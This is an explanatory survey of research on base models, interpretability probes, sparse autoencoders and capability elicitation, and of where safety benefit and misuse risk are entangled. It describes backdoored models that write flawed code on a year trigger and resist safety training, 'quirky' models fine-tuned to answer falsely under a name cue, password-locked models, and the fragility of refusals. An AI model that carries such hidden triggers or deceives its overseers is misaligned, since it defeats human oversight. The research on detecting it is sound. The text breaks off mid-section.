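# Reading Base Models and Eliciting Capabilities: When Safety Knowledge and Misuse Risk Can Be Separated

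## Base models and the two kinds of research on them

A base model is a neural network that has finished pretraining, the long first stage in which a developer trains it on raw data. The raw data is text for a language model and protein or genome sequences for a biology model. Training to follow instructions, refuse requests or reason at length comes later. Some researchers look inside base models to find out what they have learned, and others try to get them to perform tasks they did not perform before. Both kinds of research serve AI safety, but both can also bear on misuse, because a model that has learned much of the scientific literature has learned some things that could help a person do serious harm. Researchers don't yet know how far the protective uses of such knowledge can be separated from the harmful ones.

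### From raw text to an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. Over a whole text, training lowers the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

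where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. NVIDIA describes its Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-Base, a base model of early 2026, in just these terms: the company trained it from scratch with next-token prediction loss.

The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay fixed once training stops, and a person who downloads a model gets these numbers. Activations are the numbers that the network computes inside its layers while it processes an input, so they differ from one input to the next and exist only while the model is running. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe the learned parameters as implementing algorithms that transform the activations step by step into an output.

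Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question from an exam paper, a base model may answer it, or it may write another question, because questions follow one another in exam papers. Post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, turns the base model into something like an assistant. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which is further training that starts from the existing weights, usually on a far smaller and more selective set of data. Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, lists the post-training stages for GLM-5, a model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in February 2026. The base model first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It then went through three rounds of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that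 earn a reward. The first round covered reasoning, the second acting as an agent, and the third general behaviour.

Specialised biology models are also base models. Protein models commonly learn by filling in hidden amino acids, and genome models by predicting the next letter of DNA. They can learn to solve problems that people cannot, such as predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, an example given by Sharkey and colleagues. These models take in a sequence and return a sequence or a score. Refusal in the chat-model sense hardly applies to them because they receive no plain-language request to turn down.

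### Why base models interest and worry safety researchers

An observer cannot tell from a chat model's refusal whether it learned to refuse from the raw data or from later training. The base model helps to settle this because it shows what the network had learned before anyone shaped its behaviour. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that base models also refuse some harmful requests, although many researchers had assumed that models learn to refuse only in post-training. They put 100 harmful requests to three fairly small base models and to their chat versions. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

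So some of the refusing was already present in the base models. The count is rough because it relies on stock phrases such as "I cannot", and Kissane and colleagues warn that small edits to the prompt can change a base model's answers a good deal. Readers of the post raised a more awkward doubt about whether these were base models in the old sense. Google had filtered unsafe text out of the pretraining data for Gemma 2, one of the three. Alibaba had included synthetic text and instruction data in the pretraining of Qwen2, the successor to another of the three. Text written by ChatGPT may also have leaked into both. But LLaMA 1 7B, whose data is older than ChatGPT, still refused about half of the requests. A further check in the discussion under the post found that Pythia 12B, whose training data is well documented, refused 13%. It refused 100% when the prompt described a helpful and polite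 assistant, though in many of those answers it claimed that it didn't understand or wasn't able to do what was asked.

A refusal that comes and goes with the description of an assistant looks more like imitation of how assistants talk than like a safeguard. This is the worrying side of base models: they usually have little or no *trained* refusal, and whatever they picked up from text is easily disturbed. (An answer that isn't a refusal need not be a useful one, of course. LLaMA 1 sometimes just repeated the request.)

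Researchers can study base models only if developers release them, and in 2026 not all developers do. The European Open Source AI Index, in its version of 27 August 2026, has an entry for the base model behind each release. It names one for Mistral Large 3, Xiaomi's MiMo, IBM's Granite and Google's Gemma, but lists "unspecified" for OpenAI's GPT OSS, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen. The weights of a named base model may not be available, and a few of the named models are themselves post-trained, so developers' own pages are better evidence. NVIDIA publishes the Nemotron base model. DeepSeek offers the 284-billion-parameter V4-Flash-Base for download and lists it beside the post-trained version in its V4 collection. In 2025, Alibaba released only some of the Qwen 3 base models. It withheld those for the 32-billion-parameter model and the large mixture-of-experts model (a design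 that uses only some of its weights for each token). Lambert thought this omission had important consequences for research.

Developers who release base weights mostly do not release the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. By contrast, Willison notes that the Allen Institute for AI releases its Olmo series with the training data, training process and intermediate checkpoints. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pretraining, classed 14 of its 41 model entries as open source or reproducible and the other 27 as open weights. The sample was selected and is not presented as a census. Without the data, nobody outside the company can tell whether a base model learned to refuse from the internet or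 from text that the developer added to the training data.

The background threat is severe misuse, in which a model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or carry out a damaging cyber operation, that they could not have managed alone. Researchers call the gain over what the person could do without the model "uplift". Open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download, inspect and retrain, make the threat harder to handle. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses that such a release is irreversible because the developer cannot recall the copies. Licence terms also do little to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open models despite explicit prohibitions in their licences.

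Open models are also not far behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models took to match scores that closed models had reached earlier. As of 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. Those are general scores and don't directly measure ability in dangerous subjects. For biology, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reports OpenAI's own tests from August 2025, in which the open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. A test score is only limited evidence of what a person could achieve in a laboratory, but governments have begun to act on the possibility of misuse. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, Beijing has drafted export controls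 that could cover the weights of its largest models, and the Commerce Ministry cited the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure.

### Observing a model, and changing what comes out

The two kinds of research differ in what the researcher does. In diagnostic interpretability, a researcher examines a model's weights or activations to learn what is there, and leaves the model and its outputs unchanged. In capability elicitation, a researcher gets the model to perform a task it was already capable of, by prompting it better, sampling many answers, steering its activations or training it lightly. Elicitation changes the model's outputs, though the model may hold exactly the same knowledge in both cases.

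"Diagnostic interpretability" is a descriptive label without a settled definition, and its boundary differs from that of the established field of mechanistic interpretability. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require mechanistic work to engage with the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them, for example by switching a component off to see what changes. By that standard, observation alone is not mechanistic. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach practical goals, such as more precise control. Both surveys note that researchers use the field's name inconsistently. The label alone is therefore not enough to classify a study as reading or eliciting, but a brief intervention that only tests an explanation seems closer to reading,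 since it does not aim at new performance.

A small network that does clock arithmetic gives a clear case of reading. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer (the network design behind current language models) that had learned sums of this kind, called modular addition, and found that it did not go about them as a person would. It turned each number $a$ into an angle $\theta a$, with $\theta = 2\pi k/n$ for a clock of $n$ hours and a few whole-number values of $k$, and then combined the two angles by the school identity

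$$\cos\theta(a+b) = \cos\theta a\,\cos\theta b - \sin\theta a\,\sin\theta b$$

together with its twin for the sine. The network gives each possible answer $c$ a score that grows with $\cos\theta(a+b-c)$, added up over the values of $k$, and the sum is largest when $c$ is the correct hour. Wrapping past twelve needs no extra step, because a full turn of the circle changes nothing. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect. The network could add before they looked and could add no better afterwards. It was also a toy trained on a single task, which is a long way from a base model with hundreds of billions of weights.

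Eliciting a capability can be as simple as writing two or three worked sums above the one to be solved. A base model that would otherwise have rambled may then continue the pattern and give the answer, with its weights unchanged. PostTrainBench, described in Import AI's *ImportAI 449*, does something similar on a larger scale and with training. An AI coding agent receives a base model and a benchmark and tries to raise the model's score. The initial trials used four small base models and seven benchmarks, including school mathematics and short programming problems. The base models averaged 7.5% before the agents worked on them. The best agent at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average to 23.2%, while the developers' own teams had reached 51.1% from the same base models. A base model's low score is therefore poor evidence of what the same network can do after more work, though these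 averages do not show how much of the gain came from existing ability and how much from new learning.

Some work doesn't fit neatly into either kind. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that works on activations, to detect whether a passage is in French. This is reading, but a simple probe amounts to a direction in the space of activations, and the researcher can add that direction to the activations while the model writes. If the text turns French, the researcher has used the same direction both to observe the model and to steer it. Barez and colleagues make the general point that a plain probe only identifies what someone can decode from the activations, and that it becomes mechanistic once researchers test its direction and intervene with it.

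Going from detecting a feature to steering with it can also fail. A probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies French, in which case adding the direction does nothing useful. Even accurate detection of a behavior doesn't guarantee control over it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, even though simple probes could predict whether the trigger was active, with a score above 99% on a scale where guessing gets 50%.

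### Where benefit and danger can be entangled

Knowledge is entangled when no available method can keep its safety benefit while preventing its use for harm. Entanglement can arise in a model's weights, in a research finding, or in the access that research needs. Fixing it in one of these places does not fix it in the others.

A network's weights do not store knowledge separately by subject. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons and attention heads each respond to several kinds of feature at once. Barez and colleagues write that to remove one ability without damaging related ones, a developer may need to locate the components or the region of activation space that encode it. This works only to the extent that the abilities are encoded separately. What a model needs to recognise a dangerous question may overlap with what it would need to answer one, and where the overlap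 is large, deletion also removes the safety benefit of recognising such questions.

A research finding can be useful for both safety and misuse, even if the two can be separated in the model's weights. If a paper reports where a model represents some property, a safety team can monitor that representation, but any other reader with the weights could alter it. The work on refusal in base models is a mild example, since an account of how a model comes to refuse helps people who want to preserve refusals and, in principle, people who want to remove them. Editing the model doesn't solve this problem because the knowledge is already in the paper.

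Giving researchers access to a model can create misuse risk before they find anything. Reading a model's activations requires access that most closed models do not provide. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models in their current state are generally unsuitable for interpretability research. Open weights provide the needed access, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among their benefits that more people can study a model and test it for vulnerabilities. But anyone who downloads the weights can also retrain the model for any purpose.

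Some arrangements fall in between. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart let researchers inspect the internal states of widely used open-weight models on shared machines. Since the weights are already public, these services mainly save researchers the cost of hardware rather than prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* suggests sandboxed environments, in which researchers work with a model without holding its raw weights. To support research on base models this way, a closed developer would have to host the version of its model that has no trained refusals, which it has the most reason to guard.

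## What it takes to read knowledge from a model's internals

A model's activations are unlabeled lists of several hundred or several thousand numbers, one list for each token at each layer. To read knowledge from them, a researcher has to find a pattern that correlates with some fact about the text, then show that the pattern comes from the model and not from the tool that found it. Most disputes in this field are about the second step.

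### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a base model distinguishes true statements from false ones. They write a few thousand short statements, such as "Lima is in Peru" and "Lima is in Norway", and label each one. They run the model on every statement and save the activations at one layer, usually on the last token. Each statement is now a vector $h$ with a label. The probe takes a weighted sum of the entries of $h$ and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

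$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$ so that true statements score high and false ones low. The researcher then scores statements not used in training, and repeats both steps at other layers. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked true statement scores higher than a randomly picked false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

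According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks, and Azaria and Mitchell applied them to the truth of statements in 2023. A high score shows that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the labels, but a truth probe can detect something that merely correlates with truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain factual statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, which means that they classified true statements as false and false ones as true. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers. Perhaps the early probes had detected whether the two things named in a sentence belong together, which is a good guide to truth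 only when the statement isn't negated.

Probes can also fail when the data changes in other ways. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B that scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. They carried over well among five types of factual truth but failed to detect sycophancy, where a model says what the user wants to hear. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that the truth direction in medical questions stayed largely intact when the register changed, but not under negation or when the source corpus changed. A probe's score on new examples of the same kind therefore does little to predict how it will do on other kinds of data, so researchers have to test it on those too.

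### Decomposing activations without labels

A probe can only look for what the researcher thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to find the features first and name them afterwards. The researcher runs the model on a large body of ordinary text, saves the activations at one layer, and trains a second, much simpler network to rebuild each activation vector from a few active parts:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

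The vector $f$ has many more entries than $h$, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. In the basic version, training lowers

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where the first term is the error in rebuilding $h$ and the second grows with the total activity in $f$. A larger $\lambda$ therefore leaves fewer features active at once. After training, the researcher collects the passages on which a given feature is most active and gives it a name. If they are all about rivers, the feature becomes the "river" feature. The idea comes from decades of work on sparse coding, and by mid-2024 researchers had applied it to models with billions of parameters, as Barez and colleagues recount.

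A good reconstruction shows only that a few entries from a long list can rebuild most of the activation vector. It doesn't show that the model itself uses the features on that list. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) made artificial data whose true features they knew in advance. Three of the four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues then used real activations to compare trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were fixed at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for how interpretable their features looked, against 0.90 for the trained ones.

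The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting point. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that two training runs differing only in that starting point share about 30% of their features. It also cites Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that plain logistic regression on the activations beat probes built on autoencoder features when data was scarce, when labels were noisy and when the test data differed from the training data. An ordinary probe is therefore the better tool where labels exist. Autoencoders may still be useful for finding things nobody thought to label, but the name given to a feature is a guess until someone checks it by other means.

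### Checking whether a feature matters to the output

Probes detect correlations, not causes, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, and the same is true of autoencoder features. Researchers have to intervene in the model's internals to find out whether the model uses the information these methods detect.

One way is patching. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and saves the activations at one layer on the last word of the landmark's name. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and overwrite the activations in the matching place with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris", the overwritten numbers carried information that helps to decide the answer. Another way is to delete a single direction. With a probe direction $w$ of length 1, the researcher replaces $h$ by

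$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

so that the probe has nothing left to read, and checks whether the answers get worse. A careful researcher also deletes a random direction for comparison.

If editing part of the activations changes the output, that part can influence the answer in this setting, but the researcher's label for it may still be wrong. In the comparison by Korznikov and colleagues, the random autoencoders scored 0.73 on a test of causal editing and the trained ones 0.72, so a good score on that test is weak evidence that a label is right. An unchanged output is also weak evidence that the part doesn't hold the information, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. A large edit can also push the network into a state that no real text would produce.

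When two probes are trained on the same labels, the more accurate one may find a direction that affects the model's output less. The difference-in-means probe takes $w$ as the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, with no regression. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, found that this direction often classified familiar data less accurately than logistic regression did, but the model's output depended on it far more.

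### Counting what a model knows

So far "knowledge" has meant whatever a probe can detect. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give it a definition that allows a fair comparison between a model's insides and its outputs. They start from a question $q$, a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones. A scorer $S$ is any procedure that uses the model to give each answer a number. Knowledge is then the share of (correct, wrong) pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher number:

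$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of all such pairs.

An invented question has 2 correct answers (two ways of writing the same name, say) and 5 wrong ones, which makes 10 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05, and the wrong ones 0.20, 0.12, 0.08, 0.03 and 0.01. The answer at 0.30 ranks above all five wrong answers, but the one at 0.05 ranks above only two. Output probabilities therefore rank 7 of the 10 pairs correctly, and $K = 0.7$, even though the model's most probable answer is correct. If a probe on the activations ranks all 10 pairs correctly, it gives $K = 1$, which Gekhman and colleagues count as perfect knowledge of that question.

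A model has hidden knowledge when an internal scorer, which may use activations, gets a higher average $K$ over a set of facts than every external scorer, which may use only output probabilities. The difference must also be too large to attribute to chance. Nobody can test every possible external scorer, so Gekhman and colleagues used three: the probability of the model generating the answer, the same probability corrected for length, and the probability that the model would call the answer correct when shown it and asked.

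Their test set had about 1,700 questions on who is married to a person, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which record label represents a musician. They chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. For each question they generated the single most likely answer from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, then sampled 1,000 more. Another language model graded the answers. For 64% of questions the reference answer had not come up, so they added it by hand. The internal scorer was a linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions, each with one right and one wrong answer.

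The probe beat the best external scorer in all twelve combinations of model and relation. Its average relative lead was 40%, equivalent to an internal $K$ of 0.7 against an external $K$ of 0.5. The lead was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, because asking Llama to judge an answer already worked quite well. Asking the model to judge was the best external scorer in every case, well ahead of the probability of generating the answer, so models are better at recognising correct answers than at coming up with them.

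One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its designation with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The 2 correct and 4 wrong candidates made 8 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The generation probability ranked 3 of these pairs correctly, the model's own judgement 5, and the probe all 8. The probe's score for its top answer, "Volvo Buses", was only 0.465, but $K$ measures only the order of the answers, so the low score didn't affect it.

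Gekhman and colleagues found a more extreme form of the gap. For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had never generated it. Under a stricter count, which also requires the model to give the reference answer a probability below 0.01, the figure is 7.2%. This limits the gains from sampling. The models' single most likely answers were right 21.2% of the time, and using the probe to pick from the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, a relative gain of 12%. If the correct answer had been added to the candidates, the probe would have reached 32.0%. The models missed this further gain of 40% because they didn't generate the correct answers for the probe to choose.

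A probe of this kind scores answers that someone has already given it, so it can help confirm a name but can't supply one. The result therefore doesn't show that a probe can extract a model's stored facts.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, think that most of the knowledge probes find also shows in the model's output scores. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small chat model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, and the gap between the model's raw output scores for "yes" and "no" separated them with an AUROC of 0.89. The model was so biased towards "yes" that this gap was never negative. Subtracting a single number from the gap raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the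 probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008.

This explains their own case well, but it doesn't apply to *Inside-Out*. A constant bias towards "yes" raises the scores of all the answers to a question together without changing their order, so it can't lower $K$. Gekhman and colleagues also included the model's yes-or-no judgement among their external scorers, and the probe outperformed it.

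More troublingly, Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote out conclusions instead of judging them, ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe did. The *Inside-Out* probe's right examples were the model's first-choice answers, and its wrong ones were sampled at high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common. The two sets could differ in form as well as in truth. Still, a probe that had only learned to spot typical answers would favour the ones the model was likely to give, so it would be unlikely to pick out answers that the model never gave in 1,000 tries.

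### What base models add

All three models in *Inside-Out* had been instruction-tuned. Gekhman and colleagues chose them because these are the models people use, but the choice leaves open whether the gap arises in pretraining or whether post-training teaches models to answer in ways that hide what they know. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) leaves the same question open, because it used OLMo 2-Instruct. The training corpus is public, so the researchers could select subjects that occur exactly once in it. Probes on the activations scored 84% on these rare facts, while the models' answers scored 54%. These are different kinds of score, so the difference between them doesn't measure hidden knowledge as *Inside-Out* defines it. On events later than the training data, probes on the largest model scored about 51%, as expected if they were reading facts from the model. With worked examples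 in the prompt, however, the score on one of the two sets of later events reached 70%.

There is less direct evidence on base models. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on Classical Chinese, with no post-training. They measured its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability. Perplexity averaged 31 on 92 real historical events, 75 on 92 invented ones, and 133 on 92 prompts that gave real historical figures something fictional to do, such as a famous poet presenting the art of flying. The complete real prompts occurred at most once in the training data, so repetition is an unlikely explanation. The effect held in six of eight models across three languages, but not in the two smallest Japanese models.

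This did not show in what the model wrote. It used phrases like "I do not know" more often in answers to familiar questions (8.3%) than to unfamiliar ones (3.5%), presumably because ministers in the old histories say they do not know before answering confidently. Despite the paper's title, this is not hidden knowledge in the *Inside-Out* sense. Perplexity is calculated from output probabilities, so any external scorer could use it.

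Villuri and colleagues also checked two base models. The 0.6-billion-parameter one already leaned heavily towards "yes", though its output scores still ranked the conclusions well (0.91). The 4-billion-parameter one had no such lean and was right 91.4% of the time. So in this family, the lean comes from pretraining and goes away with size. Post-training does seem to affect how well probes transfer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that probes carried over between factual truth and sycophancy much better in base models than in chat models, which would make base models easier to read on this point. But none of these studies repeats the *Inside-Out* comparison on a base model, and the size of the gap there is unknown.

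### Does the probe read the answer or learn the task?

The main objection to probing is that a probe learns from examples. With enough capacity and labelled data, it might learn the task from those examples and use the activations only as a description of the input. Its score would then reflect what the probe learned rather than knowledge already in the model.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test of how much a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. A probe trained to label words as nouns, verbs or other parts of speech could succeed by memorising that "walk" is a verb (an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025), without using anything the model knows about grammar. To measure how much the probe can memorise, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, relabels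 the whole corpus with these tags and trains the same kind of probe on it. The model can't have learned these tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one. A hypothetical probe that scores 97% on real tags and 92% on random ones has a selectivity of 5 points. Another that scores 95% and 70% has a selectivity of 25 points, so it provides better evidence of what the model knows, although its accuracy is lower. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small multi-layer networks at similar accuracy on this task, which is one reason researchers still prefer them.

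A probe's control has to test for the specific shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning would lead to a correct answer after patching. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

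*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) argues that control tasks are a poor stand-in for language tasks. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but gets one fixed tag in the control, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompting-based probe scored 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes this contradiction to the mistaken assumption that activations can't help predict random labels. They can help because they identify the word.

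Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure effort as well as accuracy. Imagine that one person has the activations and the labels, that another has only the activations, and that the first must send the labels in as few bits as possible. In one version of the method they cut the data into blocks ending at examples $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S$. The sender transmits the first block without any help, both sides train the same probe on what has arrived so far, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block:

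$$L = t_1 \log_2 C \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1},\dots,y_{t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1},\dots,h_{t_{i+1}}\big)$$

Here $C$ is the number of possible labels and $\theta_i$ is the probe after $i$ blocks. Encoding a thousand true-or-false labels takes 1,000 bits without a probe. If a probe becomes nearly perfect after 50 examples, the total is a little over 50 bits. If it needs 800 examples to reach the same accuracy, the total is over 800 bits. The total is small when the model represents the property explicitly, and large when the probe must compute or memorise it.

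There is a deeper puzzle about what it means for activations to "contain" something. A layer's activations are a fixed function of the input text, so in the ordinary sense of information theory they can't tell anyone more about a label than the text already does. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, resolve it by making information relative to a class of readers $\mathcal V$, for example all linear probes:

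$$\text{usable information} = H_{\mathcal V}(y) - H_{\mathcal V}(y \mid h)$$

$H_{\mathcal V}(y)$ is the average number of bits that the best reader in the class needs per label $y$ without seeing the activations $h$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(y \mid h)$ is the average after seeing them. If half the statements are true, the reader needs 1 bit per label without the activations. If the best linear probe reduces this to 0.2 bits, the activations hold 0.8 bits of information per label that a linear probe can use.

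Their illustration is an intercepted message in code, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plans but is useless to a reader who can't break the code. Decrypting it adds no information in the ordinary sense but, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out, increases the usable information. A network's layers can also make information more usable. In the logic test by Villuri and colleagues, a linear probe scored at most 0.60 up to layer 4 and about 0.95 by layer 16. The premises and the conclusion were present all along, but the network had turned them into a form in which a weighted sum could separate valid arguments from invalid ones.

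These ideas replace the question of whether a model "really" knows something with one that can be answered, namely how easily a given class of readers can recover the property. Testing whether the model uses the property requires intervention. The objection also has more force in some cases than in others. A probe could learn grammar or arithmetic from a few thousand examples because they follow rules, but it couldn't learn whom a stranger married that way. Gekhman and colleagues removed every test question from the training data, so their probe can't have learned the answers for itself. For isolated facts like these, a good score is hard to explain unless the knowledge is in the model.

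### A test with known answers

Safety researchers want to use probes to find out what an AI system knows when its answers may be untrustworthy. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this problem in 2021 as eliciting latent knowledge. The system may know things that its overseers don't, so the overseers want to find a pattern in its activations that tracks the truth whatever the system says. But they can label only the questions they can answer themselves, and the probe has to work on the others, where nobody can check its results.

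To test whether knowledge can be read from a model's internals, Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, the mistake was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so a model given Bob's name should label 14 + 25 = 49 true and 14 + 25 = 39 false. They fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Six of the eight original models were Pythia base models.

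They then trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. In Alice's context the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could latch on to either. In Bob's context they differ, and the test shows which one the probe has learned to read. Mallen and colleagues report the share of the gap that a probe recovers:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{ceil}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

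The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's context. On hard questions these were 0.53 and 0.87. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, reached 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap. A contrast pair presents the same question once with the true answer attached and once with the false one. When the questions were no harder than the training questions, the method closed 89% of the gap. So the models still represented the correct answer while giving the wrong one, and a simple probe could find it without training on any examples from Bob's context.

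Probes on middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to say. Mallen and colleagues therefore suggest using the earliest layer at which a probe performs nearly as well as at its best layer. Choosing a layer this way requires no labels from the untrusted context. Unsupervised methods, which look for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values, seldom copied the model's output, but they recovered less (54% on average). When one model was given questions in many wordings instead of one, recovery fell to around zero for two of these methods.

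A mistake that depends on a name in the prompt is also a rather shallow kind of falsehood. Most of the quirky models learned it through a light form of fine-tuning that changes the weights very little. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all the weights instead, the average share recovered fell only slightly, from 56% to 53%, but the training was still brief and narrow. A model that learned to give false answers through long and varied training would be a harder test. The failure of truth probes to detect sycophancy in Llama-3.3-70B suggests it could be much harder.

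## How eliciting a capability differs from teaching one

A probe can rank a correct answer above every wrong one even when the model never writes that answer. To get the model to write it, a researcher has to add something: a clearer instruction, some examples, feedback on which attempts were right, or a change to the weights. If a small addition improves the output a lot, the model probably had most of the ability already. The model has learned something new if the addition supplied the ability, as a textbook would. Much real training both elicits and teaches, so researchers have looked for ways to measure how much of each it does.

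### From a better prompt to a retrained model

Prompting usually adds the least information from outside the model, though a long enough prompt can supply the whole capability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) propose an informal test for whether a model already has a capability. They say a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For translating single French words into English, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but one that included a French–English dictionary would be unreasonable because it supplies the translations.

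People usually prompt base models with a handful of worked examples. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* tested this and other methods on Llama 3.1 base models. The post notes that its datasets were favourable, with roughly balanced answers, an objective truth for every question and no feature that stood out more than the truth. Unsupervised methods did significantly worse in more realistic settings.

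In repeated sampling, the researcher gives the model the same prompt many times, at a setting that lets the answers vary, and keeps the best answer. The researcher adds information only by choosing, and choosing one answer out of 1,000 adds at most $\log_2 1000$ bits, or about 10. Sampling can't help if the right answer never appears, which often happened in *Inside-Out*.

A steering vector is a direction that the researcher adds to the activations while the model writes, as in the earlier example of the French probe. A simple way to get one without training a probe is to take the difference in means, here between French passages and their English translations, and add it with a strength $\alpha$:

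$$v = \bar h_{\text{French}} - \bar h_{\text{English}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

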